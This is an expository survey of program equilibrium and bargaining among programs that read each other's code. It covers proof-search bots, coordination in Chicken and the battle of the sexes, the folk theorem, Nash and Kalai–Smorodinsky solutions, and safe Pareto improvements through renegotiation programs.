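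Suppose both players submit the same program, which uses no randomness and has no information about which player it is acting for. Each copy reads the same text and follows the same steps, so both choose the same action. In Chicken, the two copies can reach payoffs of (3, 3) or (0, 0), but never (5, 1).

Whether this is a problem depends on how the game names its actions. If the actions are "opera" and "football", identical programs always meet. If they are "my favourite" and "your favourite", programs that choose the same action go to different places. "Insist" and "yield", in the game about the item, are like "my favourite" and "your favourite".

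The simplest remedy is a *role label*, an extra input that identifies the player the program is running for. Tennenholtz's programs have one, so a single text can contain the instruction "player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves". But something outside the programs has to assign the labels, and in Chicken the label determines who gets 5 and who gets 1. In the battle of the sexes, a program that knows its own player's payoffs already has a label, because the two players have different favourites.

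Programs can also assign roles by comparing their texts. The program whose text comes first in alphabetical order could go straight while the other swerves. This fails if the texts are identical, so the players would have to add something distinctive, such as a name in a comment. The rule also gives each player a reason to fill the comment with characters that sort early. If length is limited, one permitted text comes before all others, and both players will want to submit it, which brings back the tie.

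Random numbers avoid this race. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, where n is odd, and writes it into their program. The programs check that their texts match apart from the numbers. They then treat the numbers 1 to n as points spaced evenly around a clock face, and the player whose number is less than half a turn clockwise from the other's gets the better role. With n = 3, this is rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random is as likely to win as to lose, whatever the other picks, and ties with probability 1/n. Kalai and colleagues use sealed numbers in a similar way, but their rule for the fighting game also needs the labels "player 1" and "player 2".

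### What a shared coin is worth

In the battle of the sexes, both programs could go to the opera if a shared coin lands heads and to the football if it lands tails. Each player's expected payoff is then

½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

Without a shared coin, the best equal payoff is half as much. If player 1 goes to the opera with probability a and player 2 with probability b, they meet there with probability ab and at the football with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Their payoffs are equal only if these two probabilities are equal, which requires a + b = 1. Each player then expects 5a(1 − a), which is at most 1.25.

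A public coin would work even if neither player could read the other's code, because once it has landed, neither gains by going to the place it didn't pick. If there is no public coin, readable programs can make one from the players' random numbers, as before. In Chicken, a fair coin that decides who swerves gives each player an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3, the same as if both swerve.

The players must still agree on how to use the coin. If they use it to go to the opera with probability w, player 1's expected payoff is 2 + w and player 2's is 3 − w. Player 1 wants w to be 1 and player 2 wants it to be 0, so they now disagree about w instead of about where to go.

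### Searching for proofs in order of preference

DUPOC considers only one outcome. A more flexible program could have a list of acceptable outcomes and try them in turn:

```
search for a proof that the other program goes to the opera
    if the search succeeds: go to the opera
search for a proof that the other program goes to the football
    if the search succeeds: go to the football
otherwise: go to my player's favourite
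```

Suppose both players submit this program with a large budget. A proof that both go to the opera would make each program's first search succeed, so both would go there. The bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so the payoffs are 3, 2. If both programs instead search first for a proof that both go to the football, the same argument gives 2, 3, so which player does better depends only on the search order.

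If each player puts their own favourite first, the argument no longer works. Player 2's program goes to the opera only if its search for a proof about the football fails. To prove that both go to the opera, player 1's program would have to prove that this search fails, which is hard for the reasons given in the previous section. The two programs are also mirror images, so by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues they choose different places whatever their budget, and both players get 0.

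The players could take the order from an outside convention. Alphabetical order, for instance, would put football before opera and so favour player 2.

A flexible program also gives its opponent a reason to be inflexible. If player 2 submits "always go to the football", player 1's program finds no proof about the opera, finds one about the football, and goes there, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3.

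### A three-action game and CDEBot

Searching in order is difficult even when both players prefer the same order. Critch and colleagues illustrate this by adding a third action, encroachment, to the prisoner's dilemma. Encroaching is more tempting than defecting and does more harm to the other player.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Encroach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
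| Encroach | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Encroaching is the best reply to every action, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual encroachment, and mutual cooperation to either. A natural program would cooperate if it can prove that both players cooperate, otherwise defect if it can prove that both defect, and otherwise encroach. Critch and colleagues call this *CDEBot*. They asked for a version with a limited budget that reaches mutual cooperation with DUPOC and mutual defection with *EUPOD* ("encroach unless proof of defection"). EUPOD defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise encroaches.

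The obvious design, CDEBot, has difficulty coordinating with EUPOD. EUPOD never cooperates, so CDEBot's search for a proof of mutual cooperation must fail. But EUPOD defects only if it can prove that CDEBot defects, which requires proving that CDEBot's first search fails. As before, proving that a search fails requires ruling out a contradiction in the proof system. With unlimited searches, EUPOD can't do this because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so both programs encroach. With limited budgets, EUPOD faces the bounded consistency problem. Reversing CDEBot's two searches moves the difficulty to DUPOC, which would have to prove that the search for mutual defection fails.

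Giving CDEBot's first search a much smaller budget than its second might help. If the first search fails, one can prove this by listing every string short enough to fit its budget and checking that none is the required proof. That proof of failure could fit within the much larger second budget. But the first budget would still have to be large enough for the search to find the proof of mutual cooperation with DUPOC.

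Critch and colleagues thought existing methods might be enough to build CDEBot. Duclaux and colleagues made progress on several of the other open problems from 2022, but they don't address CDEBot, and their proof system has symbols for only two actions. The problem appears to still be open.

### Do differently built programs cooperate with each other?

Two players who agree on which outcome to aim for may still write very different programs. Oesterheld (2022) examined this for four programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, using a prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator and otherwise the same payoffs as in the first section. Three of the programs, DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot, search for proofs. The fourth, *ε-grounded FairBot*, uses simulation. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how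 the opponent's program would play against it and copies the opponent's action.

The random step keeps two programs from simulating each other forever. When two copies of ε-grounded FairBot meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping and cooperating, and every program further up the chain copies that action. The chain ends with probability 1, and both programs cooperate.

The drawback is that an unconditional defector sometimes exploits the program. The defector earns 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no more than the 3 it could earn from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3.

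Oesterheld proved that any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, under one condition on PrudentBot. When DUPOC meets ε-grounded FairBot, for example, a proof that FairBot cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate. FairBot would then cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. It follows by Löb's theorem that the proof exists. CIMCIC needs to prove only that FairBot will cooperate if CIMCIC does, and this follows directly from FairBot's code.

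The condition on PrudentBot arises because PrudentBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program defects against an unconditional defector. ε-grounded FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only with probability 1 − ε, so Oesterheld changed PrudentBot's test to require defection with probability at least θ. If θ is greater than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects against FairBot. The text-comparing program cooperates with none of the four.

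The proofs mostly ignore limits on the search budget, which leave the outcome between PrudentBot and DUPOC open.

Compatibility also depends on the programs aiming for the same outcome. Suppose two players in the battle of the sexes each submit a program like ε-grounded FairBot, which chooses its own player's favourite event with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Each chain of simulations can stop at either program, so when ε is small each player goes to the opera about half the time. The two chains use separate random numbers, so the players meet only about half the time and each expects a payoff of about 1.25, no better than if each had tossed their own coin.

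### Programs that learn by small adjustments

Machine-learning systems usually consist of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. Todorov and colleagues built a version of the program game for players of this kind. In its simplest form, each player i chooses one number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

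and θⱼ is the other player's number. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. When γ is zero, neither responds, as in ordinary play.

Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, S for being exploited and P for mutual defection. Player 1's expected payoff is

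U₁ = p₁p₂R + p₁(1 − p₂)S + (1 − p₁)p₂T + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)P.

Suppose both numbers start at zero, so that both players cooperate half the time. Raising p₁ changes U₁ at a rate of (R + S − T − P)/2, and raising p₂ changes it at a rate of (R + T − S − P)/2. When player 1 raises θ₁, p₁ rises at a rate of 1/4 and p₂ at a rate of γ/4. The total effect is therefore

∂U₁/∂θ₁ = ⅛[(R + S − T − P) + γ(R + T − S − P)].

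If R + T − P − S is positive, this is positive exactly when γ is greater than

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Above this threshold, a selfish player starts moving towards cooperation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 5 − 1 − 0) = 3/7. In Chicken, where swerving counts as cooperation, it is 1/7.

In the stag hunt above, the threshold is (2 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 2 − 1 − 0) = 0. The numerator compares hunting hare with hunting stag when the other player chooses each half the time. If stag does at least as well, the threshold is zero or negative, and the players need no coupling to offset a pull towards hare. Todorov and colleagues state this for stag hunts in general, but it depends on the payoffs. If hunting hare always yields 3, hunting stag together yields 4 and hunting stag alone yields 0, the threshold is 1/2.

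In simulations of four games, with 100 values of γ and 20 random starts per value, the players switched to cooperation close to the predicted threshold. But the formula for that threshold applies only near the starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the two players' numbers stay equal, the coupling needed to keep raising cooperation is 1/4 near full defection and 2/3 near full cooperation.

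Learning to cooperate also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, which is above both 3/7 and 2/3, the point where both players choose 5 is not an equilibrium. If one player switches to −4.5, that player cooperates about 27% of the time while the other still cooperates about 86% of the time, and the switch raises the first player's payoff from 3 to nearly 4. With γ = 1.5, neither player can gain in this way.

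In these simulations, the coupling is part of the game, so a player can't ignore the other the way a program that always defects can. Todorov and colleagues also tested players who learned how strongly to respond, using a formula that included a small neural network. When the players started with a coupling of 1.5, they reached high joint payoffs. When they started with no sensitivity to either player's number, they didn't reliably find cooperation, even though the same formula could represent it.

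## Which divisions can conditional programs enforce?

A bargain usually has more possible outcomes to target than the two in the choice between opera and football. When two players divide something, the folk theorem determines which divisions their programs can sustain as an equilibrium. The range is wide and includes divisions that waste part of the total.

### Ten coins

Two players divide ten coins. Each demands a whole number of coins from zero to ten. If the demands total ten or less, each player gets what they demanded and nobody gets any coins left over. If they total more than ten, both players get nothing.

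All eleven exact splits, from 10–0 to 0–10, are Nash equilibria even when neither player can read the other's code. If player 2 demands 3, player 1 does best by demanding 7, because demanding 6 would yield less and demanding 8 would yield nothing. The only other equilibrium without randomising is for both players to demand 10 and get nothing.

Readable programs add wasteful equilibria. Suppose both players submit this program:

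```
if the other program's text is the same as mine: demand 3
otherwise: demand 10
```

Each player gets 3, and four coins go unclaimed. In the base game, either player could claim them by demanding 7. In the program game, a player who submits any other program faces a demand of 10 and gets nothing. The two programs therefore form an equilibrium, although both players would prefer 5 each.

A player who demands all ten coins leaves the other with nothing, so each player's minimax payoff is 0. The folk theorem therefore allows every division of ten coins or fewer. There are 66 such divisions in whole coins, and 55 leave some coins unclaimed.

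Players who can't read each other's code can also waste coins, but only by randomising or by both demanding everything. If each demands 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7, each gets 3 coins on average and neither can do better by changing strategy. About a third of the time, both demand 7 and get nothing. The two programs above never demand more than the total, but they waste as much on average because they always leave four coins unclaimed.

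### The prisoner's dilemma as a bargain

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the players can bargain over how often one of them may exploit the other. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects with probability p. Their expected payoffs are

player 1: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p
player 2: 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p.

Raising p by 0.1 increases player 1's payoff by 0.2 and reduces player 2's by 0.3. All these outcomes are efficient, because player 2 can gain only if player 1 loses.

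Player 2 can always get at least 1 by defecting, so no equilibrium gives player 2 less than that. This means that 3 − 3p must be at least 1, so p can be at most 2/3. At that limit player 1 gets 3 + 4/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33, and player 2 gets 1, the same as from mutual defection. These two programs enforce it:

```
Player 1's program:
    if the other program is the agreed one for player 2:
        defect with probability 2/3, otherwise cooperate
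    if it is not: defect

Player 2's program:
    if the other program is the agreed one for player 1: cooperate
    if it is not: defect
```

Neither text can contain a complete copy of the other, so both players submit the same text, which contains both parts, as in Tennenholtz's general construction.

If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program defects, and player 1's payoff falls from 13/3 to at most 1. If player 2 submits a different program, player 1's program always defects, and player 2 gets at most 1, which is no improvement. Neither player gains by switching programs, so this is a program equilibrium.

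At the limit, player 2 doesn't lose anything by deviating either, so the arrangement is fragile. If p is 0.6 instead, the payoffs are 4.2 and 1.2, and player 2 has a reason to stick to the agreement. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other, but it covers only divisions like this second one, in which every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

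Rounding can also affect whether a division is enforceable. Tennenholtz notes that a computer stores probabilities with limited precision. With three binary digits, the nearest values to 2/3 are 5/8 and 3/4. Rounding down to 5/8 gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 4.25 and 1.125. Rounding up to 3/4 leaves player 2 with 0.75, so player 2 would do better to defect.

If the players swap roles, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 13/3. If the programs share random numbers, they can enforce every pair of payoffs in the region with corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). Only the pairs on the two edges that meet at (3, 3) are efficient.

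### What punishment contributes

The lowest payoff each player can force on the other limits how unequal a division can be. Suppose that, in the ten-coin game, player 1 receives four coins from elsewhere whenever the demands clash. Player 1's minimax payoff is then 4, so the wasteful 3–3 division is no longer an equilibrium. Player 2's minimax payoff is still 0.

Sometimes a punishment works best if it is unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trend setter and a copier who each choose style A or style B, or give up. If both choose a style, the copier gets 3 for matching the trend setter and 1 for failing to match. If the trend setter punishes the copier by always choosing A, the copier can also choose A and get 3. If the trend setter instead chooses each style at random half the time, the copier gets at most 2 on average. The copier's program may read this rule, but it must choose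 its own style without knowing which one the trend setter has drawn.

A punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out. In the ten-coin game, suppose player 2 would get 3 from an exact split but demands 10 because player 1's program has the wrong text. If player 1 demands 7, player 2 gives up 3 coins to punish player 1. In equilibrium both players submit the agreed programs, so the threat influences their choices but is never carried out, and neither player loses coins to it.

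Shops make threats of this kind when they promise to match any competitor's price. A competitor who cuts prices then wins no customers from them, so nobody cuts prices and the shops never have to honour the promise. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 which found that, in some markets, such promises lead every seller to charge the monopoly price.

The threat works only if the punisher can't withdraw it, because once the other player has deviated, the punisher would often prefer to relent. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed it in 1956. A submitted program is such a commitment, since it punishes even if its owner no longer wants it to.

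### How threats can determine a division

The minimax payoffs limit the possible bargains but don't determine which division the players reach. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) proposes a model that does. *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) summarises the model as one in which players first choose threats and then make demands. If they disagree, they carry out the threats.

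The payoffs from carrying out both threats, d₁ and d₂, form the *threat point*, also called the disagreement point. (Tennenholtz uses "threat point" for the minimax payoff, which can be different.) The *Nash solution* is the feasible pair of payoffs, u₁ and u₂, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where neither player gets less than at the threat point. It is the product of what each player gains by agreeing. When the players choose their threats, they already know that the threat point will affect the division, so each tries to move it in their own favour.

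In the ordinary ten-coin game, the worst either player can do to the other is make their demands clash, so the threat point is (0, 0). If player 1 gets x coins and player 2 gets 10 − x, the product x(10 − x) is highest when each player gets 5.

Now suppose that, if the demands clash, player 1 can spend one coin from their own savings to destroy five coins of player 2's savings. The threat point becomes (−1, −5), and the product becomes

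(x + 1)(15 − x).

This is highest when x + 1 = 15 − x, so player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 3. Player 1 gains two coins from the threat without ever having to carry it out.

More generally, if carrying out the threat costs player 1 c coins and player 2 h coins, player 1 gets 5 + (h − c)/2, as long as this is no more than 10. The threat helps player 1 only if h is greater than c. The minimax payoffs don't reflect this comparison. Player 2 can always avoid a clash by demanding nothing, so player 2's minimax payoff stays at 0 however much damage player 1 could do.

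In the prisoner's dilemma, both players threaten to defect, so the threat point is (1, 1). When player 1 defects with probability p, the product is

(2 + 2p)(2 − 3p) = 4 − 2p − 6p²,

which falls as p rises. The same is true if player 2 is the one who sometimes defects. Nash's model therefore predicts 3 each, although programs can enforce anything up to 13/3 for one player.

Kalai and Kalai show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats give the same answer when the players can pay each other in a currency that both value at a constant rate. They split the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the example with the savings, the cooperative part gives each player 5 coins, half of the 10 they can share at best. In the competitive part, player 1 can ensure that a breakdown leaves player 2 4 coins further behind. Half of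 this advantage, 2 coins, passes from player 2 to player 1.

Nash's model assumes that the players will carry out their threats. Mao points out that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle, and *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players interact repeatedly than when they meet only once, as in Nash's model. Readable programs can make a threat binding even in a single encounter. But the players in Nash's model settle their threats before they make demands, whereas in the program game they submit everything at once. In the savings example, the 7–3 split is a program equilibrium, but so are 5–5 and 2–8.

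Threats can also use up resources before anyone carries them out. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study players who spend resources on "guns", which improve their position if bargaining fails but leave less to divide. If player 1 had to pay 1.5 coins in advance for the means to destroy player 2's savings, player 1 would still buy them, because 7 − 1.5 is more than 5. The two players would then have 8.5 coins between them instead of 10. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for solutions that depend less on threats, and treats the question as open.

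### Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky?

Even players who agree on the threat point may disagree about how to divide what lies above it. The best-known alternative to Nash's rule comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most that each player could get without pushing the other below the threat point. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient division at which

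(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

Each player thus gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

Suppose player 2's purse holds only five coins, and any more would be worthless to player 2. The threat point is (0, 0). The Nash solution is still 5 each, because 5–5 has the highest product of payoffs and fits the purse. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the coins in proportion to the most each player could get, which is 10 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, so player 1 receives twice as much. That comes to 6⅔ and 3⅓ coins on average, which the players can reach with a lottery that gives 7–3 two-thirds of the time and 6–4 otherwise.

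| Most coins player 2 can use | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 6.67, 3.33 |
| 4 | 6, 4 | 7.14, 2.86 |

Both rules choose an efficient outcome, treat players in identical positions identically, and give the same result if someone rescales a player's payoffs. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls rules with these properties "standard". The Nash solution is the only standard rule that is unaffected when outcomes it wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, so shrinking the purse from ten coins to five doesn't change its result. Player 1 might object that player 2 has lost the chance to demand more than five coins and should no longer have the same bargaining strength.

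The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only standard rule with a different property, called monotonicity. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* explains that this property is desirable because, under the Nash solution, a player can lose when the options improve in that player's favour. Suppose two players can choose payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or a lottery between them, and both get 0 if they disagree. Both rules give each player 75. Now add the option (100, 70). For any payoff player 1 might get, the most player 2 can get is at least as high as before, and usually higher. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and player 2 ends up worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives both players about 77.

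Programs can enforce either rule's division in the coin example because both divisions give each player more than the minimax payoff of 0. The folk theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other, and players who disagree about which is fair may submit incompatible programs.

### Does the theory predict anything?

The main objection is that a theory that permits nearly every outcome predicts very little. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, raise it for players who bargain repeatedly and can sign enforceable contracts. A folk theorem applies to these players, so theory alone doesn't predict how they will split the surplus. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) likewise calls the lack of any mechanism for choosing an outcome a weakness of the folk theorem for repeated games. The objection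 is especially strong in the ten-coin game, where the folk theorem doesn't exclude any of the 66 possible divisions.

Nash suggested one way to narrow the choice in a demand game. Suppose the coins are finely divisible and the players are slightly unsure how many there are. Demands of x and y succeed with probability h(x + y), which drops smoothly from 1 to 0 around a total of ten. Player 1 chooses x to maximise x·h(x + y), which requires

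h(x + y) + x·h′(x + y) = 0,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes. Player 2's condition is the same with y in place of the x that multiplies h′, so x and y must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 5. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, extend earlier work that made this argument rigorous.

Readable programs weaken the argument because it relies on each player being free to adjust their demand slightly. Suppose the agreed programs demand 7 and 3 if the texts match, and 10 otherwise. A player who adjusts their demand even slightly faces a demand of 10 and gets almost nothing, so the unequal split remains stable.

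Abreu and Pearce's own answer is to suppose that each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. Rational players then imitate stubborn types and wait for each other to give in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each player can secure nearly their payoff in Nash's variable-threat model. This result depends on players being able to wait each other out, which programs that act only once cannot do.

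Social norms could also determine the division. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies which norms a society could sustain most easily when people can break them at some cost to themselves. The most easily sustained norm is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else, depending on what people are assumed to be able to do.

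Defenders of the folk theorem can reply that it identifies which divisions programs can enforce and leaves the choice among them to other considerations. In some games, this is informative. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no program equilibrium gives player 1 more than 13/3, whatever the players' norms or negotiating skill, and none has player 2 being exploited every time. The theorem also shows what would have to change to make other divisions possible, such as the four coins that player 1 receives from elsewhere.

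Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable to restrict players' commitments so that only efficient or fair outcomes remain. In the ten-coin game, a rule that admitted only programs aiming for exact splits would exclude the 3–3 arrangement, but it would still leave eleven splits, which the players would rank in opposite orders.

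## Why do readable bargainers still miss a deal, and what does renegotiation guarantee?

Programs can read each other, but their designers submit them at the same time, so each designer has to guess what the other will submit. If both guess wrong, the programs can miss a deal that both players wanted. Designers can limit the loss by adding instructions for what to do when the programs' first choices clash.

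### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé illustrate the problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with two assistants trying to arrange a meeting for their owners. Each picks one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if they pick the same one.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
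| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 wonders what player 2 will submit. One plausible candidate is an accommodating program:

```
if the other program's text is "always slot 1": pick slot 1
otherwise: pick slot 2
```

This program picks slot 1 against an opponent that will always pick slot 1, so the meeting still happens, and it picks slot 2 against everyone else. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that player 2 submits this program and a 40% chance that player 2 submits "always slot 2". If player 1 submits "always slot 1", the expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If player 1 submits anything else, both of player 2's possible programs pick slot 2, so player 1 gets at most 1. "Always slot 1" is therefore player 1's best choice as long as the probability of player 2's first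 program is above one third.

If player 2 has the mirror-image beliefs, player 2 submits "always slot 2". The programs pick different slots and both players get 0.

This result is a *subjective equilibrium*, meaning that each player's program maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, as they are here. The result isn't a program equilibrium, because either player could get 1 by switching to the other's slot.

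Trying to agree beforehand might not help. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. But a player who is 80% sure that the other will give in expects 2.4 from insisting, so two such players would both refuse the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in Chicken. They add that players may exaggerate their confidence to get better terms, so their answers may be unreliable if they are asked what they expect.

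### Improving on an unknown default

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around such disagreements. A *Pareto improvement* makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the players' instructions so that, however the original instructions would have played out, nobody ends up worse off, and in at least one case someone ends up better off. The players can therefore accept it without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened.

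In the 2022 version, the players change the goals or options of the representatives who play for them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. The parties could instead hold a lottery in which each one's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The stronger party would still have the better chance, and both would avoid the losses of war.

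In a program game, the change applies to the programs. Let p be any pair of programs that the players might have submitted, and f(p) the pair after the change. The change is safe if

U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p) for every player i and every p,

with a strict inequality for at least one player and one p.

### The renegotiation program, line by line

A *renegotiation program* has two components. Its *default program* is whatever the player would have submitted anyway. Its *proposal rule* names a replacement for each possible outcome, and the replacement must be at least as good for both players. Player 1's version works like this:

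```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      work out what the two default programs would do against each other
3      if both proposal rules name the same replacement for that outcome:
4          play player 1's part in the replacement
5      otherwise: play player 1's part in the default outcome
6  otherwise: run player 1's default program against the other program
```

Suppose the two defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both proposal rules replace any mismatch with a meeting at slot 3. In line 1, player 1's program finds that the other program also renegotiates. In line 2, it computes that the defaults would pick slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 0. Both rules replace this mismatch with slot 3, so the program picks slot 3 in line 4. Player 2's program goes through the same steps, and each player gets 1 instead of 0.

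If player 2's default had been "always slot 1", line 2 would have given a meeting at slot 1. Neither player can do better than that without the other doing worse, so the payoffs would have stayed at 3 and 1. If player 2 had submitted a plain "always slot 2" with no renegotiation, line 6 would have picked slot 1, and both would have got 0 as before.

### When does a player prefer to renegotiate?

A change that helps both players when both adopt it may still be unattractive to adopt alone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under one assumption, a player never expects to lose by turning an ordinary program into a renegotiation program with the same default. If the other program also renegotiates and names the same replacement, the outcome is at least as good as before. Otherwise, it is unchanged. To conclude that players will renegotiate, we must also assume that they do so when they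 expect the same payoff either way.

The guarantee assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation. If two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default program alone.

Taken literally, the accommodating program above violates this assumption. It picks slot 1 only if player 1's program is exactly the text "always slot 1". If player 1 wraps that instruction in a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so player 2's program picks slot 2. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 3, although player 2 never meant to punish anyone. To satisfy the assumption, the accommodating program would have to read the default inside the wrapper and respond to that.

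### What if the players propose different replacements?

The proposal rules can clash just as the defaults did. If player 1's rule replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, line 5 applies and both players get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for "safe Pareto improvement".

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce the problem by letting each program list several acceptable replacements. If the lists overlap, a *selection rule* picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, the default stands. Suppose player 1 lists slots 1 and 3, and player 2 lists slots 2 and 3. The overlap is slot 3, and both players get 1.

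The players must use the same selection rule, but they have little reason to fight over which one, because any result they could reach under one rule they can also reach under another. A player whom the rule treats badly can shorten their list until only the outcome they want is left to select.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The players can be sure of getting at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's lowest payoff among these is 1, at slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, at slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as in slot 3.

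The paper's second main result is that, under assumptions described below, being willing to renegotiate down to this point does not lower a player's expected payoff. If both players are willing, each gets at least their Pareto meet minimum payoff. The players need shared randomness to make every mixture of outcomes available.

The value of the guarantee varies from game to game. Applying the definition to the games in earlier sections gives these figures:

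| Game | Payoffs from a bad result | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 (different slots) | 1, 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0, 0 (different places) | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 (crash) | 1, 1 |
| Ten coins | 0, 0 (demands clash) | 0, 0 |
| Ten coins with the threat to savings | −1, −5 (threat carried out) | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 (both defect) | 0, 0 |

In the battle of the sexes, the guarantee recovers most of the 2.5 that a shared coin would give each player. In the ordinary ten-coin game it adds nothing, because one efficient division gives a player no coins, and a clash is no worse than that. It helps most when a breakdown is worse for both players than giving in completely. Macé and colleagues give such a case in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, where two countries divide a territory worth 100 and failure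 leads to a war in which each loses 50. The guarantee prevents the war but doesn't ensure that either country gets any land.

### Why it costs no bargaining power

Suppose player 1 hopes that player 2 will accept slot 1, and worries that adding slot 3 to its own list will prevent that. If player 2's list includes slot 1, both slots are in the overlap. Slot 1 pays player 2 the same as slot 3 and pays player 1 more, so the selection rule can't choose slot 3. If player 2's list doesn't include slot 1, player 1 gets slot 3 instead of nothing. Adding slot 3 therefore helps player 1 in the second case and does no harm in the first, provided that player 2's list stays the same.

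With lotteries, player 1 has to be more careful about what to add to its list. Suppose both lists contain a lottery that leads to a meeting at slot 1 with probability 0.8 and to a mismatch otherwise, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.4 and player 2 an expected payoff of 0.8. If player 2's list also contains slot 3, and player 1 adds slot 3 too, the selection rule might choose slot 3 because player 2 gets more from it. Player 1 would then get 1 instead of an expected 2.4.

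The programs avoid this by making their lists depend on each other. Player 1's program works out what would happen without any additions, and then adds only outcomes that satisfy two conditions:

- player 1 gets at least as much as they otherwise would, and at least 1;
- player 2 gets exactly what they otherwise would, or 1 if that is more.

If the players would otherwise get 2.4 and 0.8, player 1 adds outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 2.4 and 3. If they would otherwise get nothing, player 1 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Only (1, 1) is in both sets, so the players reach that outcome without having to agree on it in advance.

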